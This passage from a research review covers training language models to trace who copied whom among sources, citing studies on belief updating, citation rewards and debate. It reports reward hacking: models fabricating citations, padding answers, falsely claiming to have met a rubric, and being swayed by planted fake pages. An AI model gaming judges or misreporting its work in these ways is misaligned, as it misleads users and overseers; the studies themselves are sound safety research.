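The average label rose from 2.83 to 4.19, largely because the model learned to cite at all and to cite more than one page. More answers relied on a single origin, but among the answers that reached the check for independence, the share that failed it fell from 43% to 35%, so the model seems to have improved somewhat on independence too.

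The reward can also increase when an answer adds no new evidence. Suppose the inspection report is the only origin in the search results. An answer that cites only the report gets label 2 and a reward of 1/6. Also citing the press release, which adds no evidence, moves the answer to label 3 and doubles the reward. An answer that states that both pages come from one inspector earns no more than one that hides it. Zhao and colleagues note that no truthful answer can get past label 3 in such a case.

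The reward therefore measures whether an answer has independent support. Rewarding answers for reporting when they lack that support would better suit a model that is supposed to report dependency chains. The grader already lists the origins it finds when it checks for independence, but its training scored only the verdict, and the model that writes the answers doesn't have to list origins.

### Calculating what a model should believe

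In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to use a dependency chain instead of reporting one. Under their method, Latent Quotient Evidence Training (LQET), the model should draw the same conclusion from all transcripts that rest on the same origins. "Quotient" is used in its mathematical sense, where taking a quotient means treating everything in a group as the same thing. Here, transcripts with the same origins form a group.

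Each prompt has a yes-or-no question, a starting probability, each source's past record and a list of reports. Every report states which earlier report it cites, if any, and whether its author made a new measurement. In one prompt, the question is whether a valve is open, and the starting probability is 65%. Ava, who was right in eight of ten earlier measurements, checks the valve and finds it open. Cleo reads Ava's report and repeats it.

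The right conclusion follows from Bayes' rule. To allow for Ava's short record, the calculation adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives a reliability of 9/12, or 75%. Ava's report triples the odds that the valve is open (0.75 ÷ 0.25), raising the probability from 65% to 85%. Cleo's report should not change that probability.

Suppose Ben, whose record also works out at 75%, now checks the valve separately and finds it open. The odds triple again, and the probability becomes 94%. A model that mistook Cleo's report for another measurement as good as Ava's would reach 94% without Ben. If Ava measured the valve again instead, her second result would multiply the odds by only 2.5, because both of her results depend on how reliable she really is.

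Huang and colleagues read off the model's belief by comparing how strongly it favours "YES" and "NO" as its next word. This gives log-odds *z*, which they compare with the exact log-odds *t*. Training reduces a total error, called the loss, with four terms:

loss = task + 4 × invariance + 2 × update + order.

- The task term compares the model's probability with the exact one on seven transcripts about the same question.
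- The invariance term penalises any change in *z* when a transcript gains only relays or an irrelevant observation.
- The update term applies when a transcript gains a new measurement. It penalises the difference between the change in *z* and the change in *t*, including when relays came first.
- The order term penalises any change in *z* when the same new measurements appear in reverse order.

In the valve example, the invariance term keeps the belief at 85% after Cleo's report, and the update term makes Ben's measurement triple the odds whether or not Cleo has reported.

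Huang and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, three times each. They compared them with the same models trained on the task term alone. Errors and drift are in log-odds:

| Measure | Qwen3-4B, task term only | Qwen3-4B, LQET | Phi-4-mini, task term only | Phi-4-mini, LQET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the response to new evidence | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
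| Drift after eight relays | 1.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 | 0.12 |
| Separation of new evidence from copies (1 is ideal) | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.77 |

The update error fell by 41–44%, and the drift fell by 89–91%. A drift of 1.01 moves a belief from 50% to 73%, while a drift of 0.09 moves it only to 52%. Each of the eight relays quoted the model's own previous score, as might happen when people repeat what a chatbot told them.

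A model could avoid drifting by ignoring all new reports. To rule this out, Huang and colleagues compared transcripts in which the same person reports the same result, but copied it in one and measured it in the other. The last row of the table shows how much the model's belief differed between the two transcripts, relative to the exact difference. The models trained on the task term alone barely distinguished them, while the LQET models showed most of the exact difference. On simple transcripts that add one new measurement, the two kinds of model had almost the same error (0.398 and 0.404 for Qwen3-4B). So LQET had not just taught the models to ignore new reports.

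The comparison still gives LQET an advantage, because none of the seven transcripts behind the task term contains a relay. The comparison models therefore trained only on reports that brought new evidence, and could not learn that copies add nothing. In a fairer comparison, they would also have trained on the exact answers for transcripts with relays. Huang and colleagues match the number of question sets and training steps, but acknowledge that LQET uses more transcripts from each set.

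In a further test on one run of Qwen3-4B, training with only the task and invariance terms gave drift about as low as full LQET (0.098 versus 0.096) but a much higher update error (0.59 versus 0.41). Adding the update term, along with the extra transcripts it needs, accounts for nearly all of the difference in update error.

Both models also handled unfamiliar chains better than unfamiliar numbers. When Huang and colleagues changed the subject, the wording, the length of the chains or the shape of the graph, LQET reduced the update error by 69% to 92%. When they used starting probabilities and track records that had not appeared in training, LQET reduced the error by only 11% to 14%, and the models' probabilities on single transcripts became slightly less accurate. The models seem to have learned which reports count, but not a general method for calculating how much each report should count.

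Finally, they simulated a feedback loop. The more confident the model was, the more simulated people repeated its answer back to it. After three rounds with no new evidence, LQET had reduced the drift by 71% for Qwen3-4B and 91% for Phi-4-mini. The simulation did not test whether real people would repeat a model's answers in this way.

All of this assumes that the prompt correctly identifies every copy. Given that information, a simple program written by Huang and colleagues calculated the right answer for all 16,800 test transcripts by reading only the prompts. On the web, the hard part is finding out who copied whom.

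### Training the whole report

The methods therefore cover different parts of the job:

| Method | What the model produces | Does training separate copies from independent reports? |
|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues | Statements with cited sentences | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | An answer with an explanation and citations | No |
| Zhou and colleagues; Liu and colleagues | Reasoning and an answer | No |
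| Zhao and colleagues | An answer with citations | Yes, but the answer doesn't have to report the difference |
| Huang and colleagues | A preference for "YES" or "NO" | Yes, but the prompt identifies the copies |

GenProve produces more explicit links than any of these methods, but its links connect the model's sentences to the pages, not one page to another. None of these methods trains a model to find the links between pages, write them out and draw a conclusion that fits them.

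A developer could try to combine them, starting with invented worlds like those of Huang and colleagues, where the true chain is known. The developer would delete the statements about who copied whom and leave only the clues that real pages contain, such as dates, quotations and shared mistakes. The model would then write both the chain and its conclusion. One part of the reward would compare the model's links with the true ones. The other would compare the model's stated belief with the belief a program calculates from the model's own chain.

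Keeping the two parts separate would show where a model went wrong. In the bridge example, with observers who are right 65% of the time, the two independent reports should make a reader 78% sure of the crack. A model that mistakes the engineer's measurement for a relay should state 65%, which follows correctly from its faulty chain. Another model might trace all six pages correctly but then ignore the chain and state 98%. GPT-5.5 made the same kind of mistake with the papers from one clinical trial. A reward for the final belief alone would penalise both models without distinguishing their errors.

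It is hard to predict how well such training would carry over to real pages. The LQET models did poorly on numbers outside their training range, and Zhao and colleagues' planted documents show how easily a model could learn to recognise the invented pages instead of the links between them. The hand-built citation graphs for irrigation and beta amyloid could be used to test this.

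## How can a well-formed chain still mislead?

Even if every page in a model's chain exists and supports the statement that rests on it, a reader could get the wrong idea of why the bridge closed. Small chances of error add up over many links. The model may have left something out or learned to write whatever an automatic judge accepts. Somebody may have planted the pages, or the chain may be too long for anyone to check.

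### Small errors add up

A travel site might quote a podcast, which quotes an encyclopedia, which quotes the blog post about the bridge. Six links would then separate the travel site from the inspection report. If a model is right about each link 95% of the time, with independent errors, its chance of getting the whole chain right is 0.95⁶, or about 74%, down from 86% for three links.

Errors are often related, because a model that misreads one page may misread similar pages in the same way. The whole chain would be right 95% of the time if all six errors always occurred together, and 70% of the time if no two ever did. So for a single line of links, 74% is a fairly cautious estimate.

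A second route to the claim helps. Suppose six other links also lead from the travel site to the engineer's measurement. If errors are independent, at least one route is right about 93% of the time, or 90% if both routes begin with the same link to the podcast. Here, related errors reduce the benefit, because whatever breaks one route tends to break the other. If the two routes always failed together, the figure would fall back to 74%.

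A person with time to check only one link should choose the shared one. Confirming it raises the 90% to 95%, while confirming any other link raises it only to 91%.

Averaging the scores of the links can hide a fatal error. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write convincing but wrong solutions to school maths problems. As training went on, GPT-4's average score for the parts of these solutions rose, but its score for the worst part stayed very low. A model that reports a chain should therefore mark the weakest link and estimate the chance that the whole chain holds.

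### What the chain leaves out

Suppose the county had issued a flood warning the day before the bridge closed, and the model found the warning but didn't mention it. The omission wouldn't change the model's support scores, because citation recall and precision depend only on the sentences it wrote and the pages it cited.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a similar problem found while testing debate, a method of supervising AI in which two debaters defend different answers before a judge. A dishonest debater could make several claims that were each correct but misleading together. The opponent had to pick one claim to challenge, and none was false. Barnes and Christiano therefore let the debaters also argue about which answer was better, given everything said in that round. A judge of dependency chains would likewise need to assess the chain as a whole.

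True information can also mislead groups of AI agents. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that read a shared feed accepted rumours more than half the time, even after a majority vote or a review by a judge with access to the original material. The researchers suggest recording which connections an agent added to the evidence.

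Given a separate list of relevant documents, a developer can calculate

coverage = relevant documents in the chain ÷ relevant documents on the list.

If a chain cited only the four supportive papers out of the ten with primary data on beta amyloid, its support could be perfect, but its coverage would be 40%.

Few questions come with such a list. A developer could plant a contrary page among the search results and see whether the model reports it. A developer could also run two separate searches and estimate the total number of relevant pages with a method ecologists use to count animals. If one search finds eight relevant pages and the other finds six, with four in common, the estimated total is 8 × 6 ÷ 4 = 12. The searches found ten different pages, so about two are probably missing. The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to miss the same pages.

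A developer could also write a rubric for each question, listing criteria such as "mentions the flood warning". *DR Tulu* (2025) describes training a research agent with rubrics, using a judge model that scores each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1.

But models can raise their coverage while their answers get worse in other ways. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), rubric training raised coverage by five points but lowered the appropriateness of the answers by 28 points, to less than half its starting level. Judges who saw the answers without a rubric preferred the untrained model. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) reports a better balance from also requiring each part of an answer to be necessary and correct. This rule would need adjusting for dependency chains, because the press release is unnecessary as evidence, but a reader still needs to know that it only repeats the inspector.

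### Writing for the judge

A common reward is the share of an answer's sentences that the supplied passages support. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained Qwen3.5-9B to raise this share and measured what else changed:

| Training | Reward | Text copied | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 73.5 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
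| Support reward | 98.9% | 72.8% | 13.7 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| Support reward, with a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60.0 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Support reward, with a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 36.9 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

With the reward alone, the model wrote very short answers, mostly copied from the passages. The penalties reduced the copying but led to more refusals and more empty sentences, which are so weak that the question alone supports them. "The bridge closed" would be an empty answer to "Why did the bridge close?" In a dependency chain, copying also carries over any unmarked inference in the source.

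Pham and colleagues had more success when they gave credit sentence by sentence. They credited a sentence only if the model had written it in its own words, it added something to the question, and the passages supported it. Across four models and five sets of questions, the share of the models' own sentences that lacked support fell by a median of 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%.

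Models can also pad their answers with citations. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on legal questions with a reward for citations, legal terms and length. Average citations per answer rose from 0.06 to 0.61, while accuracy fell from 50% to 7%. The citations probably caused little of that fall, because the model had learned to fill its 256-token limit and usually ran out of room before giving the required "yes" or "no". All the case names that Sahoo and Shenk extracted passed a check for plausible form, but that check can't show whether a case exists.

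True statements can be padding too. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a reward for accurate claims raised precision by 25 percentage points, but the trained model's answers beat the original model's only 43.5% of the time, partly because some facts were less relevant. Adding a reward for relevance raised the win rate to 54.4% and kept nearly all of the precision gain.

These researchers chose the rewards themselves, so their results don't show how often commercial training has the same effect. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) looked for the effect in released open-weight models. The models fabricated citations in 4.8% of cases when they had only learned to predict text, compared with 56.7% after further training. Asking for citations also raised the fabrication rate by 42 to 48 percentage points more in the further-trained models than in the others,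 depending on which models the comparison included.

A simple scoring program that used only surface features of the citations scored the further-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, because they contained more citations. Naboulsi still considers it unproven that rewards caused the fabrication, because models that had only learned to follow instructions might also invent citations when asked for them. Settling the question would require changing the reward during training.

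A model can even claim to have done work that it skipped. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that increasingly told the judge that its answers met the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation the question had asked for. The researchers regraded such answers with a judge that had to quote supporting text for each criterion. A model that reports chains might similarly learn to write "I have traced every source to its origin" when it has not.

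Rewarding a model for admitting that it can't find a claim's origin is also risky. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave a search agent a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0.05 for declining to answer. When they trained it this way from scratch, it declined to answer 99.9% of the questions. They then varied the reward for declining with the difficulty of each question. For an agent that had first learned from examples, this raised accuracy on the questions it attempted from 56% to 66% and lowered overall accuracy only from 55% to 53%.

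Faults can persist through training if the reward does not penalise them. Khan and Bhuyan found that three search agents trained to give correct answers post-rationalised their citations about as often as the models they were trained from.

Developers can watch for gaming by using a second judge. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a stronger judge from another model family regraded the answers every 20 training steps. A constant gap between the two judges' scores may only mean that one is stricter, but a growing gap suggests that the model is learning to game the first. The second judge may share some of the first judge's blind spots, so people should still check a sample of the answers.

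### Sources made to look independent

Suppose a rival of the company that built the bridge publishes three pages about faulty steel, presented as the work of a resident, an engineer and a local reporter. None of the pages cites another, so a model could follow every link correctly and report three separate origins, although one person wrote all three pages.

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. The researchers replaced up to three of ten search results with invented pages that promoted a particular product or service. Models recommended it in anywhere from 0% of cases (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 31.4% (Gemini 3 Flash). These rates don't show how often manipulation succeeds on the real web, where someone would first have to get such pages into the search results.

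Gemini 3 Flash made the recommendation 39% of the time when given one invented page and 77% of the time when given three that seemed to come from different sources. Repeating a single source had little effect.

Telling three of the models to examine and cross-check their sources reduced the rate by 7 to 11 percentage points. Models can also be too suspicious. In a smaller test about software add-ons, with no invented pages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly dismissed the real product or its add-ons in 8 of 10 cases. Chen and colleagues argue that systems should track provenance and check whether sources are independent, but they did not test this.

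Having more agents read the same pages doesn't add evidence, as Marc Bara argues in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*. A new report is evidence only if it adds information about the answer beyond what the earlier reports gave, however different its wording. The text alone may not show whether it does. In the earlier example, two reports of a crack justify 65% belief if one is a copy and 78% if they are independent, but they could read the same in either case. Anyone who has only the text must give the same answer in both cases and will be at least six percentage points off in one of them.

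Bara also had a small language model read memos about fictional companies and estimate their revenue. A program combined the estimates as if they were independent and gave a range that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. The range contained it 94% of the time with one estimate, but only 26% of the time with 32 estimates from the same memo. A method that allowed for the shared memo gave ranges that contained the true revenue between 85% and 94% of the time. When 16 estimates each came from a different memo, the two methods did equally well.

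Merging reports that look alike didn't solve the problem. Changing how the reports were written shifted the number of groups the software found by 1.4 on average, while a fourfold change in the number of memos behind them shifted it by only 0.04.

Provenance records can reveal a shared origin but can't rule one out, and someone may have lied about where a report came from. A false record can do more harm than a missing one, since later models tend to follow it. A model should therefore write "I found no shared origin" and explain what it checked, instead of calling two sources independent.

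### Arguments too long to check

Suppose an engineer uses load calculations, traffic records and steel tests to build a 400-step argument that a bridge was closed because of a crack. The county then reveals that it closed the bridge because of a flood warning. This shows that the argument contains an error, but not where it is. If only one step is wrong, someone who checks 20 steps at random has a 5% chance of finding it.

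Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a very large number that mathematicians can prove, without finding its factors, is not prime. A dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but would have to factor the number to find out which. The dishonest debater can likewise insist that the honest proof contains an error they can't locate.

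They concede that a judge could probably tell these two arguments apart, because factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. They found no such clue in debates about physics. Honest arguments there were also long, with around 30 steps before the debaters had written out even half of them. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single step.

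Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to check or robust enough to survive several errors. If the 400-step argument could fail only when at least 40 steps were wrong, checking 20 random steps of a failed argument would reveal a wrong one about 88% of the time.

Large citation graphs are often easier to check than their size suggests. In the irrigation networks, for example, a reader looking for evidence can go straight to the few documents that contain supporting data. A long series of inferences has no such shortcut, and writing out every step may be impossible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version of an argument people can judge may be too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own version is short.

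*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that nobody has to find the faulty step. One AI, the prover, splits its argument into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability. The prover must then pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither side can find a flaw, the estimator wins. In the RSA example, the estimator could give both of the dishonest debater's claims low probabilities, and the prover couldn't show that either was wrong without factoring the number.

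An honest estimator can provably win on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computation. An honest prover is sure to win only if it can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. So the method rejects some correct arguments. An earlier version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, but this has since been corrected. The result is theoretical, and no models were trained this way.

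### Training for answers that people can check

Kirchner and colleagues tried to make the arguments themselves easier to check. They used a prover-verifier game, which repeats two stages:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. A larger model, the prover, learns to play two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns one for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.

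The sneaky solutions become training examples for the next verifier, which should then be harder to fool.

Contractors also tried to check the solutions, with 45 seconds for each one. Training the model only for correct answers made its solutions much harder to judge. After the game, the helpful solutions were about as easy to judge as the starting model's and reached the correct answer more often. Contractors got worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions, though that result came from a pilot study with design flaws.

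Kim and Lee (2026) note in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the model trained with the game solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only for correct answers. They tried using two models instead. One learned to solve problems, and the other learned to rewrite the solutions so that a verifier could check them, with a reward for keeping the same answer. The rewritten solutions were correct 56.9% of the time, almost the same as the originals (57.0%), while a single model trained to do both reached only 22.3%. Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check the rewritten solutions more easily. A rewritten solution also doesn't have to follow the reasoning that produced the answer, so it could be a justification made up afterwards.

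Both studies used maths problems with known answers. A developer could adapt the game to dependency chains by inventing worlds in which the true chain is known. A sneaky model would learn to write chains that hide a shared origin, leave out the flood warning or bury one bad link among hundreds of good ones, and the verifier would learn to catch them. The verifier would still have no training on tricks that the sneaky model never found.
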